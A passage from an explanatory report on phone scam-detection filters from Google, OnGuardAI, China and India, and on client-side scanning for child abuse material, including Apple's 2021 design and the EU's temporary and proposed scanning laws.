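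Google has enforced its rules strictly in other cases. According to Chipp.in, it once blocked updates to the VPN company Windscribe's extension because it wanted the extension to have a single, narrow function. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million installations, after a security firm found hidden code for collecting browsing histories. The code was disabled, and ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports no evidence that it had sent any data. The stores can evidently act before harm occurs, but in that case too they relied on an outside firm to find the code.

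Comparing each version of an extension with the previous one is a more direct way to find such changes. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos did this in *You've Changed* (2020), using more than 900,000 versions of Chrome extensions collected over six years. They first looked for unusual changes in user ratings, then isolated the code that had made harmless extensions malicious and searched other extensions for similar additions. They found 143 malicious extensions.

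The search for similar code might have found Urban VPN's update, but the ratings would have been little help. Few users can see where a VPN sends their conversations, even though they can tell whether it unblocks a website. The extension averaged 4.7 out of 5 in April 2025, and still did in the Chrome Web Store listing for the May 2026 version, after almost 20,000 more ratings.

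## Scam detection on phones, by Google and by governments

Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, around 25% more than in 2024 and the highest total on record, according to the FTC. Nearly one report in three was about an imposter, such as a caller pretending to work for a bank or a government agency, and imposters took $3.5 billion. Some of their costliest scams begin with a fake security alert and persuade people to move their savings, supposedly to keep the money safe.

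The FBI, which counts internet crime separately, received about 453,000 complaints of online fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 per complaint, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that people aged 60 and older lost $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds. The FTC and FBI totals can't be added together because a victim may report the same loss to both agencies. Neither total includes unreported losses.

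Filters for calls and texts can prevent only some scam losses. Scams that began with a text message cost Americans $470 million in 2024, up from $86 million in 2020, but that was less than 4% of the fraud losses reported in 2024, according to FTC figures in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). In 2025, scammers contacted people most often by text, but social media accounted for the largest losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Investment scams accounted for about half of the money lost. Such a scam may start with an advertisement or a friend request, then move to a chat app for weeks of conversation. A company that wants to prevent more of these losses has an honest reason to read more of people's messages.

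### How Google's filters work

Google's call filter is optional, never runs on calls with contacts and keeps no audio. According to Google's help page, the filter starts listening when any other call could be a scam, and beeps at the start and every few minutes after that. Pixel 9 and later phones analyse the speech with Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini language model, and older Pixels use simpler models. If the model rates a scam as highly likely, the phone alerts the user, who can end the call or tap "Not a scam".

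Google consulted banks and other financial institutions about the scams their customers were encountering. Its documents don't explain how the phone decides which calls "could be scams", or how confident the model has to be before the phone alerts the user. Those two settings largely determine how many legitimate calls the phone monitors and how many of them it interrupts.

Google Messages, the default texting app on most Android phones, has a similar filter for conversations with people outside the user's contacts, but it is on unless the user turns it off. Google explained the difference by saying that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which the phone already stores. People expect a spoken conversation to disappear, so it makes sense to ask before listening to one.

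The filter for notifications from other chat apps, such as WhatsApp, is also on by default, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. A suspicious message gets a red warning icon and a "Likely scam" button. If the user marks the message as harmless, the filter stops checking that conversation for a while. Because the filter works from notifications, it generally receives a stranger's messages but not the user's replies.

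| Filter | Default setting | Where the analysis happens | What can leave the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Off | The phone | Nothing from the conversation |
| Google Messages | On | The phone, and apparently Google's servers for some unencrypted messages | Links, and messages the user reports |
| Notifications from other chat apps | On for Pixels | The phone | Messages the user chooses to share |
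| Enhanced Protection in Google Messages | Off | The phone and Google's cloud | Context from conversations with unknown senders |

### What leaves the phone

Google has changed its description of its message filter since the first version. In October 2024, it announced improved detection of fake delivery notices and job offers, and promised that "the content is never sent to Google unless you report spam" (Google, 2024). *Your chats stay private with spam detection*, which seems to be an older version of the current help page, makes the same promise about spam detection in general.

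The current page is less strict. Google now says that it uploads any link in a message to check whether it is malicious, and that it "may also ephemerally process the contents of unencrypted messages" and use the resulting signals to train AI models. This processing allows spam detection for people whose phones can't run the filter, so at least some of it presumably happens on Google's servers.

When Google launched Scam Detection for texts, The Stack asked what the sentence about unencrypted messages meant. Google replied that only messages users had flagged as scams went to its servers for training. That seems inconsistent with the help page, which doesn't limit the processing to flagged messages. Less privacy is at stake than it might seem, because phone carriers can already read ordinary text messages and the clause doesn't cover encrypted chats. Still, a user who relied on Google's October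 2024 promise would have had to reread a help page to learn that the company had qualified it.

In October 2026, Google began offering an opt-in Enhanced Protection mode alongside the existing Standard Protection, according to Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*. Enhanced Protection sends the context of conversations with unknown senders to larger Gemini models in the cloud, through the Private AI Compute system described earlier. A larger model can presumably follow a scam that unfolds slowly better than one that fits on a phone. If so, every improvement in the cloud models will give Google and its users another reason to send messages there.

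### Protections that don't read conversations

Simons (2026) reported in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that the October update also extended the notification filter, previously exclusive to Pixels, to phones from eight other makers, including Xiaomi, Motorola and OnePlus. On the newest phones, Enhanced Protection now uses Gemini Nano to assess unfamiliar links. It draws on current information from the web, so it can catch a fraudulent site too new to be on any list.

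Several of the other additions need no access to conversations. Pogorelec reports that Android will stop apps from turning on call forwarding in the background, and will display a warning if the user types a forwarding code on the dial pad. A scammer who forwards a victim's calls can receive the one-time passwords that a bank reads out over the phone. Another addition blanks out login fields and payment screens in Chrome while the user is sharing their screen. In December, Sharma reported that Android would also stop people from enabling Developer options, a menu of technical settings, during calls with unknown contacts, because scammers talk victims into changing their security settings.

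These measures make it harder for a scammer to benefit from a successful lie. They work without detecting the lie, so they reduce the user's privacy very little. The case for listening to a call depends on how much fraud would remain with all of them in place, and Google hasn't published an estimate.

### What Google has measured

Google says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. According to its footnote, this counts every time its software blocked something or warned a user, so the figure includes any mistakes. If 1% were mistakes, Google would be wrongly blocking or flagging more than 100 million calls and messages a month.

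In a survey, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts, according to a forum summary of *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, a Google post from October 2025. If 20% of iPhone users had received none, for example, the figure for Android users would be about 32%. Some of the gap could be due to good filtering, but scammers may also target the two groups differently, and people may not remember every scam text or recognise it as one. The survey also can't show what share of scams the filters catch.

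In a February 2025 comparison of four phones, which Google paid for, the security firm Leviathan ranked the Pixel 9 Pro first. The comparison was based on free features that are on by default, so it apparently gave no credit for the call filter, which is off by default. Counterpoint Research later found that Android had the most comprehensive AI protections of any mobile platform, which is a judgement about the range of features. In December 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) cited another recent outside evaluation to support Google's claim that it offers the highest level of built-in scam protection.

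For the call filter, Google has said that Gemini Nano outperformed other models in testing and that beta users reported being more cautious. It gave no numbers for either claim. It also describes how Majik B., an IT professional, hung up on a fake bank employee after a warning appeared. Stories like this make it very plausible that the filter has saved some people from serious losses. But the public documents contain no detection rate, false-positive rate or estimate of the money saved, so nobody outside Google can do the base-rate calculation described earlier with real values.

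Google could measure how much money the filter saves by inviting a random group of users to turn it on, since it is off by default, and comparing their fraud losses over a year with everyone else's. Suppose 0.5% of people normally lose money to phone fraud each year, the filter halves that risk, and the invitation persuades an extra 20% of the group to use it. The fraud rate in the invited group would fall from 0.5% to 0.45%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 300,000 people in each group. That is a lot for a university but not for Google, which says the filter already helps millions of people. Measuring the losses would be harder, because it would require a large survey or help from banks. Linking bank records to phone settings would also create a new privacy risk.

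### The dispute over the call filter

Google demonstrated an early version of the call filter in May 2024. The next day, several prominent privacy experts criticised it for somewhat different reasons in Lomas (2024), *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn*.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, was worried that a model that can recognise the conversational patterns of a scam could also recognise those of someone seeking an abortion, helping gay and transgender people find resources, or planning to expose wrongdoing at a technology company. She described the filter as a path to "centralized, device-level client side scanning".

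Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, predicted that models would eventually scan people's texts and calls and report illicit behaviour. He thought service providers might refuse to carry a message unless the phone proved it had scanned the message. The phone could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would confirm the scan without revealing the message. Independent apps that didn't scan would then stop working. Green expected the technology to be efficient enough within "a decade at most".

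Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, expected legislators to want to use the infrastructure for other purposes. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, welcomed the scam filter and liked that it ran on the phone. But he pointed out that a model that can warn someone about a conversation could also stop them from continuing it, or report them.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi replied the following day in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He thought the experts had confused software that analyses private content on the device with software that reports what it finds. Phones and computers have analysed private content locally for decades. Apple's Mail program scans every email for spam, and Apple's photo library recognises faces and pets. Kobeissi had campaigned against Apple's plan to scan photos for child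 abuse material because that system would have reported matches from the start, whereas Google's filter reports to nobody. He called Green's prediction a slippery slope, found Olejnik's and Veale's concern about function creep "somewhat reasonable", and asked for evidence that anyone was planning to repurpose the filter.

Two and a half years later, the warnings about new subjects and compulsory reporting have not come true for Google's filters. Google's documents describe new kinds of scam, such as fake jobs and romances that lead to bogus investments, but nothing unrelated to fraud or spam. The alerts still go to the user. Nothing in the documents resembles the proof of scanning that Green predicted, though he allowed up to ten years for it. European legislators want messages scanned for child abuse material, but they proposed this in 2022, before Google's filter existed, so the filter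 can't have given them the idea.

The critics were right that the capability would spread. Google first demonstrated it on calls, and it now also covers texts and notifications from other companies' chat apps, on phones from many manufacturers. On its own phones, Google turned it on by default for texts and chat notifications. In one situation that Olejnik might recognise, Android also goes beyond warnings and hangs up on callers impersonating a bank, although it identifies them by checking with the bank's app, not by analysing the conversation.

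Kobeissi's reassurance was conditional on the analysis being "truly completely local". His argument holds up well for the call filter, which remains local, but it doesn't cover Enhanced Protection, which sends messages to Google's cloud. Those messages are protected by encryption, isolated servers and Google's promises about them. These safeguards may well be good enough, but the case for them is separate from Kobeissi's.

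He also asked for examples of similar technologies that had been misused. Avast and Onavo only partly qualify, since their products were already sending data to the company. Urban VPN is a closer match, and it supports both sides. The harm came from sending users' conversations to a server, as Kobeissi would expect, but the company could start sending them overnight because the extension already had local access.

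Google has much more to lose than Urban VPN did, and many more researchers examine its software, so a secret change seems unlikely. Neither safeguard would prevent Veale's scenario, in which a government orders an open change, because Google would be complying with the law. Kobeissi's demand for evidence of a plan doesn't help much with this risk, since the government that gives the order may not have been elected yet.

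### Sending calls to a server and warnings to relatives

OnGuardAI, a start-up based in Montréal and Atlanta, launched a call filter in the United States in August 2026. The app, designed mainly for older people, monitors calls as they happen for signs of manipulation, such as emotional pressure. If it finds any, it immediately texts the user and a family member a list of the warning signs and suggested actions, according to BetaKit's *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (2026).

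The service relies on call forwarding, which implies that calls pass through the company's systems for analysis by its software. Its chief executive, Richard Gotlieb, told BetaKit that "the economics only work where carriers don't charge for call forwarding", which explains why the app isn't yet widely available in Canada. Gotlieb says the company never keeps recordings or transcripts and stores no data about a call once it ends. Customers can't verify this by monitoring their phone's traffic, because the audio leaves the phone whether or not the company stores it. The company charges a subscription, so it has a way to make money without selling data.

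Alerting a relative addresses a weakness in Google's design. Someone who thinks they are talking to their bank's fraud department may dismiss a warning on the phone, especially if the scammer has told them to expect one. A daughter who is alerted by text can ring the landline. Gotlieb started the company after his father's experience with a scam caller convinced him that people who know the warning signs can still be tricked.

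But the alert also reveals something about a private conversation. If a widower is discussing a loan with an honest but pushy salesman, or arguing about money with a new partner his children dislike, a false alarm would send his son a list of what seemed suspicious about the call. Relatives commit some of the financial abuse of older people, and a controlling relative would find these alerts useful. It would be safer to let users choose who receives the alerts, replace that person without the person finding out, and see exactly what the text says.

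### China's National Anti-Fraud Centre app

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, released the National Anti-Fraud Centre app in March 2021. The app warns users about suspicious calls, texts and other apps, and lets them report fraud to the police. To do this on Android, it asks for access to data including call records, text messages and the list of installed apps. Users register with a phone number, and Chinese law requires carriers to verify each subscriber's identity.

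The fraud is real, and much of it comes from criminal groups abroad, including in compounds in Southeast Asia. The police promoted the app heavily. Installing it was officially voluntary, and no national law required it, but press reports from 2021 described local officials pressing residents to sign up and some schools and employers requiring it. People can't easily refuse in those circumstances.

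In September 2021, the Financial Times reported that the app was on more than 200 million phones and that police were using it to identify and question people who had looked at overseas financial news sites. A user in Shanghai said the police contacted him after he visited an American financial news service. They asked whether he had contacts abroad and whether he often visited foreign websites.

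Some of this has an innocent explanation. Fraudsters build fake foreign investment platforms, so a visit to an unfamiliar financial site could be a sign that someone is about to lose their savings, and a call from the police might prevent the loss. But a well-known news service isn't a fake trading platform, and the question about foreign contacts has more to do with political control than with protecting money.

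The report is based on interviews with people the police had contacted, so it can't show how often this happened. The app's role is also somewhat uncertain, because Chinese authorities can monitor web traffic through the carriers and may not have needed the app to learn which sites people visited. If they detected the visits that way, deleting the app would not have protected anyone. An anti-fraud law that took effect in December 2022 has since given the wider system a firmer legal basis by requiring carriers, banks and internet companies to watch for suspected fraud and act on it.

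### India's order to preload Sanchar Saathi

India's Department of Telecommunications launched Sanchar Saathi as a website in 2023 and as an app in January 2025. People can use it to report suspected fraud, block a lost or stolen phone, and check which mobile numbers are registered in their name. It can also check a handset's IMEI, the 15-digit number that identifies a phone to the network, which criminals alter or copy to disguise stolen phones. On Android, the app asks for access to call and message logs and the camera, among other permissions. Unlike Google's filters, Sanchar Saathi depends mainly on official records and user reports, and its stated functions don't include listening to calls.

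On 28 November 2025, the department gave manufacturers and importers 90 days to install the app on every new phone sold in India. They were to add it to phones already in shops and warehouses through a software update. The app had to be visible when the user first set up the phone, and manufacturers had to ensure that its functions were not "disabled or restricted". Reuters revealed the order on 1 December.

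Opposition politicians called the app a tool for snooping. Reuters reported that Apple did not plan to comply. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that people would have no meaningful way to refuse the app. It also warned that a later update could turn a tool for checking IMEI numbers into one that looked for banned apps, flagged VPN use or searched message logs. Whittaker and Veale made the same argument about Google's filter, but the Indian government would not have had to pressure a company first, because it already controlled the app.

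The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, replied that snooping was not possible and would not happen, and that anyone who didn't want the app could delete it. His claim about deletion could be consistent with the order if the clause about disabling functions applied only to manufacturers. But the order didn't say that users could delete the app, and a phone company trying to obey it would have had good reason to stop them.

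The government also pointed to Sanchar Saathi's results. According to figures Reuters reported at the time, it had helped recover more than 700,000 lost phones, block more than 3.7 million lost or stolen ones and cut off more than 30 million fraudulent connections. These numbers are substantial, and recovering a stolen phone visibly benefits its owner. But they are the government's own counts, and they give little indication of how much money was saved. They also don't show that preloading was necessary, because people achieved these results with a voluntary app and a website.

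The government withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after issuing it. It said that 14 million people had downloaded the app and were supplying information on about 2,000 frauds a day, and that 600,000 had registered in a single day, ten times the usual rate. It said this growing acceptance meant compulsory installation was no longer needed. But the surge came during the controversy, which had given the app a great deal of publicity, and the objections are a more likely reason for such a quick withdrawal.

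The withdrawal left Sanchar Saathi as a voluntary download. It did not repeal the telecom security rules the government had relied on, so a future government might not need a new law to try again.

### Control, refusal and reporting

How these tools detect scams matters less to phone users than other differences between them. Compared by detection method alone, Google's call filter would be closest to OnGuardAI, since both analyse speech for signs of manipulation, and Sanchar Saathi would rank among the most harmless, since it mostly looks things up.

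| Tool | Main method | Who controls it | Can the user refuse? | Who learns of a suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's call filter | A model analyses speech on the phone | Google | Yes, it is off by default | The user |
| OnGuardAI | Software analyses forwarded calls | A start-up | Yes, it is a paid subscription | The user and a relative |
| National Anti-Fraud Centre app | Checks on calls, texts and apps | The police | Officially, but with strong pressure to install | The user and sometimes the police |
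| Sanchar Saathi, as ordered in November 2025 | Official records and users' reports | A government department | Unclear from the order | The department, when users report |
| Sanchar Saathi, after the withdrawal | Official records and users' reports | A government department | Yes, by not installing it | The department, when users report |

The two entries for Sanchar Saathi describe the same software. Millions of people used it without much protest until the government tried to put it on everyone's phone. People then objected to losing the choice of whether to install it, and to who would decide what the next version did.

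Being able to refuse a tool is also a practical safeguard, because a provider that starts misusing it will lose some users if they find out. Nobody can leave a compulsory system, so its controller has less reason to keep users' trust. On a work phone, the employer may make this choice for the user even without a government order. Lee and Farafonova announced that organisations can now set a policy that turns on Advanced Protection on the Android devices they manage. This set of security features includes stronger defences against scams.

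The harm a false alarm does depends on who receives the alert. On a Pixel, it might waste a few seconds; with OnGuardAI, it might start a family argument; in China, it might lead to questions from the police. Who receives the alert also affects what the system's operator gains by widening the search. Google learns nothing from an alert that stays on the phone, so it would gain nothing by adding political topics to its call filter unless it also changed where the alerts went. A police force that already receives alerts would gain information from every topic it added.

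The detection method still matters for some risks. A thief who broke into OnGuardAI's systems might be able to listen to live calls, but a break-in at Google would expose no calls from Scam Detection. A tool that never reads messages also avoids the risk of misinterpreting them. But on-device analysis would offer little reassurance if the law made the filter compulsory and required it to notify the police, who could then identify the user even if the conversation stayed on the phone.

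## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Many email, messaging and photo services search their users' files for child sexual abuse material and report what they find to the authorities, usually without telling the user. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, the best-known tool for this, in 2009. American companies send their findings to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to police around the world. American law requires companies to report abuse material they know about, but not to look for it.

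Most scanning for child abuse material happens on companies' servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this, but client-side scanning would get around the encryption by checking images and messages on the phone before they are encrypted.

### Three detection tasks

The easiest task is to find copies of images investigators already know about. An ordinary digital fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by resizing the picture. A perceptual hash changes only slightly after small edits. In a simple version, the software shrinks a picture to an 8×8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Resizing the picture might flip three or four of them, while an unrelated photo would differ in about 32. The software reports a match if two hashes differ by no more than a set number of bits.

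That tolerance also produces mistakes. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) defines a collision as two images that look different to a person but have hashes within the limit. A looser limit catches more edited copies but also causes more collisions.

New images aren't on any list of known abuse images, so a classifier has to judge whether a picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. The answer can depend on facts outside the picture. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had flagged photos that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

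Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, is even harder to detect. Each message may be harmless on its own, and a child's aunt might send the same one. The software may not have either person's age.

Suppose a service handles 100 million images a day. A hash system with a false-match rate of one in a million would wrongly flag 100 of them. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about a million. Checking each of those for 30 seconds would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, who would be looking at strangers' private photos. The service could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging an image, but the classifier would then miss more abuse.

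### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to check photos that iPhone users were about to upload to iCloud, its storage service. It would have worked as follows:

1. Apple takes hashes of known abuse images from NCMEC and at least one child-safety organisation under a different government, and keeps only those on both lists. It encrypts the result and puts it on every iPhone.
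2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes a perceptual hash called NeuralHash and looks it up in the encrypted list. The encryption prevents the phone from learning whether the photo matched.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo.
4. Each matching voucher gives Apple's server one share of a key. With fewer than about 30 shares, the server can't open any voucher.
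5. Above that threshold, the server can open the vouchers for the matching photos, and an Apple employee looks at the copies.
6. If the employee confirms that they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

The fourth step uses threshold secret sharing. If a secret is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, one point on the line reveals nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A more complicated curve can require 30 points. Phones would also have sent some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's real matches below the threshold.

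Suppose that one innocent photo in a million matches the list by chance. If Apple acted on a single match, it would wrongly flag about 1% of users with 10,000 photos, or 10 million out of a billion. With a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging such a user falls to about 4 in 10⁹³, assuming false matches are independent. Even for someone with a million photos, the chance is below one in 10³².

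The calculation assumes the matches are independent. Forty photos of the same child on the same beach may have nearly identical hashes, so if one matches by accident, many of the others might too. Human review would probably catch that mistake.

The one-in-a-million rate also applies to ordinary photos, not ones designed to match. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same hash. An attacker could send 30 such pictures to a victim whose chat app saves images automatically. Apple replied that this was not the final version, that its server would check matches with a second, secret hash, and that a person would review them before Apple reported anyone. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* notes that researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ, another widely used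 hash.

The threshold offers no protection against a changed list, because if someone adds a protest poster, every match with the poster is correct. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* reports experiments in which tampering with 5% of the list was enough to recognise more than 40% of photos of a chosen place. This worked better when the hash was more tolerant of edits to the images.

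### Why Apple withdrew it

More than 90 civil society groups and many cryptographers asked Apple to drop the plan. They mainly feared that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple said it would refuse. It said that every country would get the same list, that no single government could add to it, and that its reviewers would report only child abuse. Anyone who objected could turn off iCloud Photos.

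These safeguards work well against secret tampering by one organisation. They are weaker against a government that passes a law, because a country where Apple wants to sell phones can order it to use a national list and skip the review. Apple also chose to limit the search to photos being uploaded to iCloud, and the same software could have checked every photo on the phone.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In August 2023, its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple had rejected the second argument two years earlier. Its change of mind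 carries weight because few people knew the design better, but it doesn't prove that the critics were right, since Apple also makes money from its reputation for privacy.

Apple kept a companion feature called Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images on their devices and doesn't report the images to the authorities. Tsai (2025) wondered in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* whether this feature would satisfy a European scanning law. A reader replied that it was built to protect children from such images, while the law aimed to catch adults who share them.

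### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups argue that companies find child abuse material only if they look for it. ECLAG's *Briefing note on the proposed Regulation combating child sexual abuse* (2025), from a coalition of such groups, counts more than 20 million reports worldwide in 2024, covering over 63 million images and videos. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google made about 1.5 million. The two companies run different services, but Apple's users probably weren't thousands of times less likely to store abuse images.

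The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says in its campaign *The petition no one would sign* that reports from EU services fell by 58% in the 18 weeks after one major platform stopped scanning in 2020. The fall is good evidence that scanning produces reports, but it doesn't show how many of the missing reports would have helped a child.

Each month, reports from companies contribute to about 800 arrests and the protection of about 1,200 children, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. When Europe's legal basis for scanning was about to expire in March 2026, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, stressed how important this material was to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

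Other figures in the campaign are less relevant to private messages. The IWF acted against more than 312,000 webpages in 2025, 63% of them hosted in the EU. Anyone who finds such a page can report it, and removing it doesn't require access to private messages.

The case for looking beyond known images is stronger than it was in 2021. ECLAG says AI-generated abuse material increased by 400% in 2025. The hash of a newly generated image isn't on any list, so only a classifier or a person can find the image.

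Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in a 2022 paper that they had found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be made safe in many situations. They suggested having several child-protection groups agree on the list of material to scan for, much as Apple had planned. They didn't present a finished system, and their employer's work includes intercepting communications, but they answered critics in technical detail.

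### The case against

The best-known critique of client-side scanning is *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which 14 security researchers, including Bruce Schneier, published in October 2021. It argues that the technique searches everyone's devices in advance, without suspicion or a warrant. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarizes what appears to be the same paper as concluding that such scanning is bulk interception spread across every device.

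The researchers say a government could widen the system's search, a criminal could break into the scanner, and a controlling partner could plant images on a victim's phone. They also note that only policy would restrict the software to abuse images, since it can search for whatever is on its list.

Levy and Robinson disagree with them most strongly about whether outsiders could prevent a change to the list. Ordinary users can't inspect the list, because publishing it in a usable form would let offenders test which of their images it covers. Apple proposed letting independent auditors confirm that the list came from the child-safety groups. That would expose a secret addition by Apple, but it would be little help if the groups themselves added something, or if a law required them to.

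Scientists have also sent European legislators a series of open letters, starting in July 2023 with more than 300 signatories, according to EDRi's *Open letter*. The latest, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories from 34 countries on 1 December. They say recent research has found PhotoDNA and similar tools much less precise and secure than their makers claimed. Offenders can evade the tools easily, and attackers can make innocent people's files match. The signatories see no sign of a reliable system that detects new abuse images or grooming with error rates below a few percent.

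That last claim is hard to test because companies publish little about their classifiers, and AI models have become much better at following conversations. A provider can also reduce false alarms by accepting that it will miss more abuse. But abuse is so rare that a system would have to do far better than "a few percent" before anyone could sensibly run it on billions of messages.

The signatories also worry about teenagers. Two 16-year-olds who exchange intimate pictures may not know that software could flag them. A reviewer who correctly recognises the pictures as sexual would still expose the people the law is meant to protect.

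### The EU's temporary rule

In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of phone calls began to cover messaging apps and web-based email. Companies that were already scanning messages needed an exemption to continue, so in July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary one that allowed scanning but did not require it. The EU later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament backed extending the exemption again, with conditions, by 458 votes to 103. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted no changes, and talks failed five days later, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). With no extension agreed, the exemption lapsed.

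The Council then sent the Parliament its own text. At this stage of EU lawmaking, such a text stands unless a majority of all members, including those absent, votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, opponents of scanning fell short of the votes needed to reject it, but the Parliament passed several amendments, as the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records. One of these excluded encrypted messages. The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July.

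The new rule, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until 3 April 2028. It lets companies look for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, but only to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse. They may not scan audio, or any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning before encryption. Companies may keep data on a suspected case for up to 12 months.

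Software that scans text must not be able to work out the substance of a conversation and may detect only patterns that point to abuse. A language model might recognise grooming most accurately, but it works by interpreting what people say, which seems hard to reconcile with this condition.

A person has to confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reports them. The rule has no such requirement for matches with known images, so a company could report one that nobody had looked at. This gap is more dangerous if the scientists are right that attackers can forge matches. Apple's abandoned design would have required human review in every case.

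### The proposed permanent law

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to detect all three kinds of abuse. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". In November 2023, the Parliament supported narrower orders, approved by a judicial authority and used only as a last resort. After three years of disagreement, the Council agreed on a position in November 2025 that would drop compulsory detection and make voluntary scanning permanent.

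*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) shows from leaked documents that the Council wants to let companies choose to scan everyone, while the Parliament wants to compel them to scan only suspects, with a judge's approval. When a company chooses to scan, its users can avoid it only by using another service, so in this respect the Parliament's compulsory version would leave most people freer.

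As of 5 December 2026, negotiators have not reached an agreement. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next negotiating session is due on 8 December. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, at least nine countries want permanent permission to look for all three kinds of material, while others would limit it to images or to known images. Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to exclude encrypted messages.

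That agreement may not last. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The change wouldn't compel any company to scan this way, and the five that currently scan under the temporary rule (Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo) would each have to decide whether to build it.

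### How accurate and useful are the reports?

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and considered 106,353 of them (about 52%) criminally relevant. Some of the rest were false alarms, but police can also find a report not criminally relevant because German law differs from American law. Opponents of scanning often describe all of the rest as false alarms. The figures include reports about public posts as well as private messages, so they can't be used to calculate the error rate of message scanning.

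The apparent error rate of reports sent to Irish police depends heavily on what counts as an error. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that police there received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in 852 cases, or 20%, and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives. The error rate is therefore 11% if only false positives count, but about 80% if every report without confirmed abuse material counts. The police also kept data on people they had cleared, so a false match could leave a lasting record.

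The European Commission has reviewed the temporary exemption twice. In its 2025 evaluation, it concluded that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, according to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, also says the Commission couldn't connect the scanning to convictions. After more than four years, the governments that want to make scanning permanent should be able to say how many offenders it helped convict, although the missing data don't show that it is useless.

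Better figures may come soon. The July rule gives companies six months to publish their error rates, and member states a year to publish how many children police identified and how many offenders courts convicted. The previous rule had similar requirements, but the data were incomplete.

Even complete reports would leave out the abuse that scanning missed, and wouldn't show whether police would have found the same offenders another way. Researchers might learn more by comparing investigations before, during and after the months in 2026 without an exemption, although cases often take years and some companies may not have stopped scanning.

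### Has scanning spread?

People who predict that scanning will spread may mean that it will cover more subjects, more kinds of content or encrypted services, or that a temporary permission to scan will become permanent.

| Measure | Content | Encrypted messages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rule, 2021 | Known and new images, grooming | Not expressly excluded | Lapsed in April 2026 |
| Commission proposal, 2022 | The same, by compulsory order | Included | Not adopted in this form |
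| Temporary rule, 2026 | Known and new images, grooming | Excluded | In force until April 2028 |
| Irish proposal, 2026 | Voluntary scanning, made permanent | Express protection removed | Under negotiation |

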